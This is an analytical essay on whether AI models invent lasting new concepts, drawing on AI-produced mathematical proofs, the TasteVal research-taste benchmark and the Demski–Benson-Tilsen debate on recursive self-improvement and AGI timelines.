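The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. On the night of the release she sent her first impressions to Aaronson, her husband and a fellow computer scientist. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", and described the construction as recursive, meaning roughly that the code is built from smaller versions of itself. She said it was neither the long code nor its more compact relative, the short code, and called it "some alien craziness".

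This is the strongest judgement of novelty that a specialist has given on any of these results. The result also partly matches Lopez's example of a model that solves a mathematical problem with a new definition that people find compelling and useful. The paper does contain a new definition, but Moshkovitz did not find it compelling on a first reading. She could hardly read the paper without AI help, and had to ask OpenAI's Astra model to put together basic claims scattered across it. Aaronson wrote at the time that almost nobody had understood any of the proofs in the release.

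It is unclear whether the code will shorten other work. Moshkovitz noted that OpenAI's model had also proved the main applications of the conjecture without going through the conjecture. If those proofs rely on the same code, it is already useful for more than one theorem. She still thought there might be a proof based on the half-space code, which she considers natural. If somebody finds one, people may keep the theorem and forget the new code. Researchers also had ideas of their own. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone result as rumours of the AI proof spread.

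### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers thin out. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives a simple version. Suppose each whole number x above 1 had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. According to the hypothesis, the actual number of primes up to n differs from the number this predicts by not much more than √n. For n = 1,000,000, the prediction is about 78,627 primes and the actual number is 78,498. The difference of 129 is less than √n, which is 1,000.

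Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude. The proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean code. By Alpöge's account it descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a related but easier problem. Stepanov's method limits the number of points with some property by finding a polynomial that is zero at every one of them, several times over. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated m times at each of N points, then

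mN ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m

If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a zero repeated ten times at each of several points, there can be at most 100 such points. More repeats at each point lower the limit. But repeated zeros depend on derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative.

Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then suggested imitating the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, an existing operation that turns one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. The chain would have about √X links to handle the primes up to X, or about a thousand for the primes up to one million. Alpöge thought this would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

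Stepanov's method and theta lifts are both old, but using such a long chain in place of repeated zeros appears to be new. This substitution is also an analogy between distant parts of mathematics, and Benson-Tilsen had expected models to fall well short of people at making new analogies. Alpöge and Claude share the credit, because Alpöge chose which method to imitate and where to try it, and he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end.

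The neuroscientist Tony Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. To show how widely the proof ranges, Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five machine-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29 percent of the links between its steps joined different fields, both the highest figures of the five.

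This fits the idea of recombination on a very large scale, but the evidence is rough. The sorting relied on the names of files and of the results inside them, and Zador says he isn't a mathematician. The proof might also touch more fields simply because it is so long. And Alpöge describes a few surprising choices that made the rest possible, which sounds more selective than Deep Blue's search.

Nobody can yet say whether the chain of theta lifts will be useful elsewhere. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge released the Lean code without a paper for people to read. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first put the written version at over 250,000 pages, then said this was a joke and that it was about 60,000.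 In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three results of that day by how well people had digested them, and put this proof last. He ranked a proof about fluid flow first, which Alpöge and two colleagues had written for people to read, with heavy AI assistance.

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight, so they don't count the recent AI results as proofs. The theorem is true whichever definition of proof we use, but they are right that people have gained little insight from it so far. We can infer less from this about the model, because Claude may have used a powerful new idea that nobody else has extracted from the code.

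Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively, perhaps very soon. In a lecture in the summer of 2026, which McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao said mathematicians should put more emphasis on giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". If the right proof still uses the chain of theta lifts, that will be good evidence that Claude found a lasting concept. Otherwise, the idea may have been useful only for reaching the first proof.

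Specialists do study AI results when they can read them. An earlier result from Claude showed that more than 67.25 percent of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function are not repeated and lie on the single line where the Riemann hypothesis places them. Three weeks after the announcement, Youness Lamzouri gave a special talk on the result at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn. A talk is an early sign of interest, but it is much less than people using the method in their own work.

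### A rule that keeps nothing in place

The invariant subspace problem starts from the fact that every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space has an eigenvector, and the transformation maps the line through that eigenvector into itself (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*, 2026). Mathematicians use such lines to break a complicated transformation into simpler parts.

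The problem asks whether something similar holds in a Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions. Its points can be endless lists of numbers. For example, one rule moves every number in a list one place to the right and puts a zero in front. This rule has no eigenvectors, but it keeps a smaller part of the space in place, because a list that starts with zero still starts with zero afterwards. For decades nobody knew whether every such rule that can't stretch lists without limit keeps some part in place besides the zero list and the whole space.

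On 2 December Anthropic published a rule that keeps no smaller part of the space of lists in place. An internal Claude model found the rule, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. No smaller part stays in place because, when the rule is applied repeatedly to any list except the zero list, combinations of the results come arbitrarily close to every other list. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes the rule in lay terms as a stack of tiny shifting blocks. The auditors rebuilt the Lean proof separately and ran it through three checkers, which all accepted it.

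The rule is certainly a new mathematical object. But mathematicians already had similar examples in Banach spaces, a broader class in which angles need not exist, and shifts are among the most familiar operations in the field, so the rule may be a very clever new combination of known ideas. Anthropic released a paper along with the Lean code, so the result should be easier to learn from than the Riemann proof. Specialists should find out fairly soon whether the arrangement of blocks helps with other questions, but in the first days of December they had hardly had time to try.

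### Chess concepts that passed to grandmasters

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) shows that people can learn concepts from a machine even when nobody has put those concepts into words. The study used AlphaZero, which was trained by self-play without any human games.

AlphaZero represents a chess position as a long list of activations. The researchers compared the positions along the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with those along a worse line. They looked for a direction v in the activations that satisfied

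v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the list for the better line and z⁻ the list for the worse one. They preferred directions that drew on few activations, and treated each direction as a possible concept, something that AlphaZero was playing for.

Many such directions would be useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. They also kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

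Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better the second time. However, four players is a small sample, and some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the puzzles. The grandmasters saw only moves, with no explanation, so it is hard to know exactly what they learned.

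AlphaZero's concepts do better on the three checks than most of the mathematical results. They were absent from the human games, they helped in many positions, and a few people could learn them. But AlphaZero isn't a language model, and it needed millions of games. The study is good evidence that training can put new concepts into a network's weights, but it doesn't show whether a network can learn them from a few examples.

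### Finding an idea once and keeping it

AlphaZero could use its concepts in every later game. But a language model that finds a new construction during one long search has to find it again the next time it would help, unless somebody saves the construction or trains the model on it. Suppose a search costs $10,000 and reading a note about the construction costs $10. Using it on 50 more problems would cost $500 with the note and $500,000 without it.

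The published accounts give no clear case of a model using its own invention on a different problem. The Riemann work ran over several weeks, and its later steps had to build on earlier ones, but this was within one project, where a mathematician kept track of the steps and the written results accumulated. This suggests that a model can keep using new ideas for a while if they are written down.

In the best example of an idea moving between problems, a mathematician, Alpöge, made the connection. He wrote that he recognized an earlier argument from OpenAI as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros, and he counts OpenAI's choice of results among the things that helped him. The idea that Claude later developed therefore came partly from another company's AI-assisted work.

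Researchers could test this directly with the Unique Games code. They could give the model that invented it a new problem that the code should help solve, first with no reminder of it, then with a one-page description, and finally after training the model on the paper. If the model succeeds only with the description, it can use the concept but hasn't retained it. If it quickly reinvents the code without help, it could already derive the idea easily from its existing weights, so there was less need to store it.

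Later models will probably train on the published proofs. But models tend to learn little from a single document, so a concept is more likely to end up in their weights if mathematicians take it up and write many papers about it. The code may never end up there if people can't make sense of it.

### How the predictions have done

Tao made the clearest wrong prediction, though he was not part of the dispute about concepts. In October 2026, as Zador recounts, he told a podcast that the Riemann hypothesis was still out of AI's reach, and guessed that joint work by people and AI might bring further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. His more careful remark in March, that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before, has held up better. The chain of theta lifts may well count as such a connection.

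The three years in the commenter's prediction ended around July 2026. Of the four mathematical results, only the refutation of Erdős's conjecture came before then. Many papers will surely cite it, which would meet the commenter's threshold on a loose reading. But most will cite it for settling the problem, and there is no sign yet that a tenth of the field uses its abstractions. The prediction probably held, though perhaps by only three months if the Unique Games code becomes widely used.

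Byrnes was describing the situation in March, so later results can't show that he was wrong about it. But given what Mullainathan and Moshkovitz have said, those results make his statement harder to repeat without qualification. The words "useful" and "frame" still make it defensible, since none of the four results has yet given mathematicians a connected set of ideas that changes how they understand older ones.

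Benson-Tilsen also said in 2023 that he would be pretty impressed by a smaller sign, a model that could tell valid proofs from invalid ones across a reasonable range of mathematics. Models have since gone well beyond that. His main standard, concepts of human quality at a human rate, is too vague to score because nobody counts how many good concepts a mathematician produces. OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems. If 1 percent of those contain a concept that lasts, one model produced three or four at once, which is more than most mathematicians produce in a career. The release might also contain none, and people will have to read the proofs to know.

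## How a skilled user of existing concepts could speed up AI research

Suppose the proofs in OpenAI's October release turn out to contain no concept that lasts. The model still made progress on hundreds of problems. A model that did as well in AI research might improve AI systems without ever forming an idea as deep as angular momentum. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay had something like this in mind when they stopped regarding weak concept learning as a "big obstacle" to AGI. Their argument has five steps:

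1. People rarely invent powerful new concepts, and these concepts spread through society slowly.
2. AI research already has a large stock of concepts, which books and papers describe in detail.
3. Much of the progress in AI comes from applying and combining those concepts.
4. A model that uses them skilfully can therefore improve AI systems.
5. The improved systems can do more of the next round of work, and may eventually get better at learning new concepts too.

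Most of the argument depends on the third step, which the reader left unstated and the first step doesn't establish. If a field gets a powerful new concept once in ten years, a skilled user of old concepts can keep busy for the other nine, but the new concept may be what made those nine years productive. The slow spread of ideas gives the argument clearer support, because a model that has read the whole literature can apply a method from a neglected paper years before most researchers hear of it.

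Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made a stronger version of this point in his 2025 debate with Benson-Tilsen, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* He thinks the failure to combine insights from separate papers in one system has held AI back for more than 50 years. A professor's vision of how a mind works may take several generations of graduate students 30 years to build. If AI tools cut that to a few weeks, researchers could try all the neglected ideas and learn from the results, though people would still supply the ideas.

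### Which parts of research need a new concept

A research project usually goes through six steps: choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it, interpreting the result, and deciding what to do next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well models plan AI experiments, gives an example task that illustrates these steps. The researcher has about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must select 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the trained model's average prediction error, with every language weighted equally.

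An obvious first attempt is to give each language an equal share, about 55.6 million tokens. But there are only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the model would have to train on all of the Zulu text between four and five times. The researcher might then test whether that much repetition helps.

| Step | In this example | When it would need a new concept |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Ask which documents to train on | Nobody has yet recognized the problem |
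| Design an experiment | Give each language an equal share | Every known method fails |
| Write the code | Build the list of documents | Rarely |
| Run it | Train the small model | Almost never |
| Interpret the result | Compare the improvement with chance variation | The result fits no existing explanation |
| Decide what to do next | Repeat Zulu less, filter out spam, or stop | The known options have run out |

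A competent researcher could do this whole task with familiar concepts. Most days in a laboratory are probably like this, including many spent choosing and interpreting. Researchers need new concepts mostly at a few moments, and even afterwards it can be hard to tell whether one was needed. The transformer, for example, changed the whole field, but earlier networks already used attention, so someone very skilled at combining known parts might have found it.

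### How much the slow part holds back the rest

Those few moments can matter a great deal once everything else gets faster. Let s be the share of research time that goes to work needing new concepts, and suppose AI does nothing to speed up that share but makes the rest k times faster. The whole then speeds up by

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 10 of which are spent on work that needs new concepts. If AI makes the other 90 days' work ten times faster, that work takes 9 days and the whole project takes 19, a speed-up of about 5.3 times. Even if that work took no time, the 10 days would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed 10 times. This limit follows from Amdahl's law in computer science.

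| Share needing new concepts | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 percent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

The answer therefore depends mostly on s. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company used its own models up to May 2026, treats direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work. If s were 5 percent, the limit would be a 20-fold speed-up, and s could be smaller still because most direction-setting does not need a new concept. But s should be measured as a share of elapsed time. If a field waits four years for an idea and then needs four years to develop it, s is a half, however few hours anyone spent having the idea.

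Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks the ideas that matter for AGI are of this slow kind. He says that most researchers never have one, and that the few who do have usually struggled with the subject for a long time. In his view, ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many of these ideas. He accepts that AI can speed up the research that leads to AGI, but doubts that the speed-up is likely to be much more than a factor of two. He doesn't use the formula, but if AI makes the other work ten times faster, a total speed-up of two corresponds to s = 0.44.

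He also objects that, as far as he knows, the large AI companies are not working on the ideas that AGI needs, so working three times faster would not bring it closer. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that all the work leads to the goal.

Work that needs no new concepts, such as checking the ideas a laboratory already has, can also hold up research. For example, as Anthropic engineers began to produce more code, human review became a bottleneck.

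### When one improvement leads to the next

A faster laboratory is only the first round of recursive self-improvement. The improved AI has to make further improvements, and these may get harder to find. Suppose the first round doubles the efficiency of AI research, the second gains half a doubling, the third a quarter, and so on. The total number of doublings is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

and two doublings make a fourfold gain. After one round research is 2 times as efficient as at the start, after two rounds 2.83 times, after three 3.36 times and after four 3.67 times. It never passes 4, although every round improves on the last.

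If each round instead gains a fraction r of the doublings in the round before, the total is 1/(1 − r) doublings:

| Gain compared with the previous round | Total doublings | Final gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 | 4 times |
| 80 percent | 5 | 32 times |
| 90 percent | 10 | 1,024 times |
| 100 percent or more | No limit | No limit |

Anything that keeps later rounds productive raises the limit on the total gain. More computing power lets researchers test improvements that previously required more than they had. Better AI systems may be better at finding improvements, which raises r directly. A new concept can also make new, easy improvements possible. If it restarted the series with another full doubling, the total gain would rise from fourfold to sixteenfold.

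So the argument from existing concepts could still hold even if the ceiling is low. If a fourfold gain were enough to produce a system that forms good new concepts, that system could start the next series. If it were not enough, progress would stall until people came up with the missing idea themselves. Nobody knows how large a gain would be needed, or whether gains of this kind could produce such a system at all.

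A limited gain could still have large effects. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds the possibility credible. He thinks recursive self-improvement would still be one of the biggest issues in AI because of the speed-ups it might bring.

### Models against experts at planning experiments

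Jaffe and Sherburn use "research taste" to mean the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal tests how well models design experiments and interpret results. In each of its eight tasks, the model under test describes experiments in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, so the tested model can't do well merely by being a better programmer. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, an AI chip.

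The researchers also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task with the same limits and coding model. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The researchers used the best attempt on each task as the human standard.

The main measure is

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

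for reaching the same score. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model gets there in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of about 0.03.

The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. The multiplier can double without the results getting much better because late improvements take so long. If an expert spends the last 20 of 40 hours raising a score from 95 to 100, a model that is only slightly better may reach 100 in half the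 time.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked how original the solutions were. They had a Claude model search the literature and sort 540 of the models' chosen solutions into four classes:

- *Tuned* solutions follow an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings.
- *Composed* solutions put together several published parts that nobody had combined in that way.
- *Modified* solutions change the structure of at least one published part.
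- *Invented* solutions contain at least one part that does not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 was invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 further experiments, including failed ideas, from the most efficient tenth of the attempts. Among attempts with a multiplier of at least 0.5, most solutions were composed, which makes them new combinations on the scale of newness. Modified solutions were rare before GPT-5.6.

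The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their solutions, 20 percent were tuned, 72 percent composed and 8 percent modified. This is the best direct support for the third step of the argument, since a model can evidently outdo good researchers on realistic AI problems by choosing and combining known ideas well. The tasks may favour that approach, though. With 40 hours on one chip and a score to maximize, an expert has little reason to try a strange idea that will probably fail, but might try it in a three-year project.

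The models were also weak at interpreting results. The strongest experts first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same training run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it could mistake luck for progress. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

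### Who sets the goal

In every TasteVal task, people had chosen the problem and written down how to score an answer. To see how much this helped, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, the scores during the attempt, and the validation examples that models could normally check their work against. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see the scoring method. Both models usually responded by building their own tests, as researchers do when they aren't given a score.

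Choosing the problem is even harder to test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers agreed with each other on an estimated 77 percent. Models seem to be further behind people here than in designing experiments, but the test measures agreement with current opinion, so it would mark a model wrong for preferring an unfashionable proposal that proved right ten years later.

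Anthropic reports the same pattern from its own work. Before releasing a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the original code left, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a real-world training speed-up. People set the goal, and the correctness checks showed clearly whether the model had met it.

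In a more open-ended project, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and decided how to score it. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

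Another Anthropic experiment tested something closer to deciding what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models only the work before the detour and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It judged Opus 4.5's choice better 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent. When Anthropic instead chose 127 moments at which the researcher had made a good decision, the models' choices were judged better only about 20 percent of the time. The models could often improve on a researcher's mistake but seldom on a good choice, so a laboratory would need to tell the two apart to know when to follow a model's suggestion.

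### How much of AI's progress needed new ideas

Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through "eureka!" moments. Its exceptions include the transformer and also mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Such ideas arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude now does this kind of work well.

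Anthropic's figures suggest that this has made a considerable difference. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. If that were right, AI would be unable to speed up at most a quarter of their work, since a larger share would keep the overall gain below fourfold. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat smaller. The survey also asked about output, which is easier to estimate than research progress.

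How often new ideas appear doesn't show how much each one contributes. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of general capability has grown almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. The change came around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and AI companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning. If those methods caused the speedup, a single shift in training nearly doubled the rate of progress.

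It is less clear that this shift needed a new concept. Researchers had used reinforcement learning for decades, and Demski points out that they already knew models did better when asked to reason step by step. They combined the two by training models on their own successful reasoning. Supporters of the argument can call this a good combination of existing ideas, while sceptics can call it a rare insight, but in either case people came up with it.

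### Estimates of whether progress could sustain itself

TasteVal gives forecasters a measured rate to use in their models instead of a guess. Jaffe and Sherburn tried this with an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues of when AI could keep speeding up its own progress. For that to happen in the model, each extra point on Epoch AI's index has to raise research effort by about 17 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual increase at about 9 percent, but they left research taste for later work.

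On TasteVal, the best models' efficiency has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index since December 2025. In the notation of the economic model, that is

ln 2 / 4.6 ≈ 0.151 per point

or about 16 percent more research from the same experimental computing. If AI ran the entire laboratory and no research money went to people, this would be enough for self-sustaining progress over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the money still went to people, it would be enough only in the upper half of that range. It would not be enough at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending.

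The same measurement has a large effect on the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model that treats research taste separately from coding. With parameters chosen by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, 51 percent of its simulations produce a runaway in which better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. Using the rate from TasteVal raises that share to 88 percent and moves the median date for artificial superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

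Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations, not forecasts. For the second, they assume that the abilities TasteVal leaves out, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve as fast as the ones it measures. Benson-Tilsen would reject that assumption. Jaffe and Sherburn also warn that progress so far has come from shallow and moderate optimization, and may slow if further gains require new ideas.

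### Computing power as the slow part

A laboratory that has all the ideas it needs may still have to wait for chips to run its experiments. Suppose a 100-day project consists of 60 days of thinking and coding and 40 days of waiting for experiments to finish. If AI made the thinking and coding instant, the project would still take 40 days, a speed-up of 2.5 times. Experiments limit the speed-up here as missing concepts did in the earlier calculation, but a laboratory can buy more chips, and nobody knows how to get a missing concept by spending more money.

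Better judgement can reduce the wait without new hardware. If an expert needs 2.3 times as much computing as a model to reach the same result, using the model cuts the 40 days to about 17, and the overall speed-up rises from 2.5 to about 5.8. This assumes the result from TasteVal carries over to a large laboratory, which it may not. Its tasks use a single chip, and some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, which a company can discover only with an expensive run.

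Models can also spend more time thinking and less time experimenting. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. The model appeared to become 1.38 times as efficient, though the uncertainty range included no improvement, and total cost rose 53 percent. It often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result and decided in advance when to abandon an experiment.

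A researcher who can predict a result accurately doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best model closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90 percent of the gap around October 2030. Prediction works best when an experiment resembles earlier ones, so it saves the least computing on really new ideas.

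Computing power also limits how long progress can continue at its present rate. In the 2025 debate, Demski cited Vladimir Nesov's estimate that the computing used for the largest training runs was growing by a factor of about 3.55 a year, or 160 over four years. Demski thought this growth could not continue beyond 2030 without something quite extreme, and might falter after 2028, as money, electricity and construction ran short. If larger training runs were the only change in AI over the following five years, he would give superintelligence by 2030 at most a 10 percent chance.

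In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen had already objected to forecasts based on computing. The researcher Carl Shulman had argued that AGI was unusually likely in these years because developers were moving so quickly through the range of computing power it might need. Benson-Tilsen replied that this argument works only if developers are increasing every input that AGI needs. He thinks one of those inputs is original thinking about the nature of intelligence, where each insight often depends on the one before, so hiring more people barely speeds it up. Many of the new researchers also work on scaling or varying existing ideas.

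### What follows from everything people know

Demski argues that a model could speed up progress by getting more out of existing knowledge. He uses the term *deductive closure*, which he took from someone at an earlier live discussion, for everything that anyone could conclude by combining what people already know. Suppose one paper describes a way to train networks on data full of errors, and another describes a huge, cheap collection of such data. The idea of using the method on that collection belongs to the deductive closure even if nobody has read both papers.

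He then imagined an *inductive closure*, which adds whatever patterns the existing evidence supports. For example, a model might compare hundreds of papers on failed training runs and find that one setting usually caused the failures, even if this wasn't stated in any single paper. The model could then draw conclusions from that pattern, look for further patterns in those conclusions, and so on. Demski cited work by Treutlein and colleagues, in which a model inferred functions from their outputs, as a sign that training can already do a little of this.

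These closures are upper limits, and the models of 2025 were far below them. Demski found that a model could explain category theory like a good textbook but made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly unusual way. Its attempts at new proofs were often circular. He suspected that training had made models too likely to give the answer a user wanted, and that better training could fix this. The proofs of late 2026 suggest he was right to expect improvement, at least in mathematics.

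Tsvi Benson-Tilsen doubts that the most important knowledge is in the texts. Mathematicians publish the finished argument and leave out nearly all of the failed ideas and small judgements that led to it. A model trained on their papers therefore learns from the results of discovery but not from the process. He also thinks the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues only attached a new name to something the model could already represent.

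His point about the texts is convincing for pretraining but weaker for reinforcement learning, which can reward a successful line of reasoning that nobody wrote down. Demski expected that a model that kept improving at proving theorems would eventually have to invent abstractions in its chain of thought. The new code in the Unique Games proof may be an example. AI research has fewer perfect checks than mathematics but many more than most sciences, because a researcher can train a model and measure what it does.

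### Fixing one weakness after another

Someone at the same live discussion compared Demski's position to whack-a-mole. Each time Benson-Tilsen named something models could not do, Demski would suggest a fix, but there would always be another weakness nobody had named yet. Sceptics about AI safety plans often use the same argument against their opponents. On this view, anyone who confidently forecasts superintelligence should have an understanding of intelligence general enough to cover the weaknesses not yet named.

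Demski answered that a failed attempt is much less serious in capability research than in safety. If a safety measure fails on a superintelligent system, there may be no second chance, but developers whose model can't do something can try again. Once models are good enough at AI research, they can find and fix the remaining weaknesses themselves. He thought this was easier because models would first need to match people only at the work that leads to better models, not at everything. He also cited the BabyLM results as evidence that poor sample efficiency is not built into the technology.

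Benson-Tilsen agreed that developers would keep adding tasks to the list of things models could do, but he denied that this amounts to creativity, which he thinks AGI needs. He compared it to harnessing more horses to a carriage. Doubling the horses makes a stronger vehicle, but adding horses won't move a skyscraper, because that takes several new technologies. He thinks AI progress will continue, but mostly because people keep finding new kinds of ideas when the old ones run out.

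Demski and Benson-Tilsen agree that new ideas have mattered but disagree about how large they need to be, and using "new concepts" for ideas of either size hides most of that disagreement. Demski had seen two big changes in training, learning from human ratings of answers in 2022 and learning from automatically checked reasoning in 2024, and he counts them as the sort of idea that companies can produce about every two years. Benson-Tilsen has in mind ideas as large as probability or universal computation.

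### Their forecasts

At the start of the debate, Demski put the chance of fast, unbounded self-improvement by 2029 at about 50 percent, and Benson-Tilsen also quoted him as saying 60 percent by 2030. Demski admitted that his estimates depended heavily on whom he had talked to recently. He expected superintelligence in decades after talking with Benson-Tilsen, and in less than ten years after talking with Kokotajlo.

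By the end he had lowered his estimate to about 30 percent. If a major change in training came only every two years, there was time for one or two more before AI research assistants began to make a large difference. For an intelligence explosion to happen before 2030, either those changes had to be enough, or larger training runs alone had to produce the necessary assistants before the money ran out around 2028. He was not sure either would happen.

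| Forecaster and date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen, 2023 | AGI: 3–10% in the next 10–15 years, another 40–45% in the following 45 or so, median around 2075 |
| Benson-Tilsen, 2025 | Less than 4% that the AI companies' current kind of work leads to AGI by 2030 |
| Demski, start of the 2025 debate | About 50% for unbounded self-improvement by 2029 |
| Demski, end of the 2025 debate | About 30% for an intelligence explosion before 2030 |

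The definitions differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. In the comments, Benson-Tilsen put his own probability of AGI by 2030 even lower, around 0.5 to 1 percent. He didn't understand how Demski could reach even 30 percent without evidence that existing methods contain the core of general intelligence.

Demski had asked him to imagine a world two years later, in 2027, where programming and mathematics with AI mostly "just work" but the models are still not very creative. He gave a 30 percent chance that people with such tools could build superintelligence in a few more years. As of December 2026, much of what Demski described has already come true. A commenter who doubted short timelines had said they would reconsider if models could handle realistic software tasks of 8 to 16 hours. According to Anthropic, the testing organization METR has since found that Mythos Preview can work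 for at least 16 hours, though METR's usual standard is success on half of the attempts.

None of this has to change Benson-Tilsen's mind, because he expected models to do more tasks. He can point out that TasteVal found no inventions during the months when the models' efficiency was doubling fastest. Demski can reply that the experts didn't invent anything either, and that the models beat them.

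## Strategic ability without new concepts

The reader who thought existing concepts were enough for recursive self-improvement also thought a model could far surpass people at strategy without new ones. *Strategic capacity* is the ability to choose plans that serve a goal and adapt them as other people or AI systems pursue their own goals. A company needs it to enter a rival's market and a union needs it to negotiate a pay deal, but a person solving a grid puzzle doesn't, because the puzzle doesn't respond to the solver's moves.

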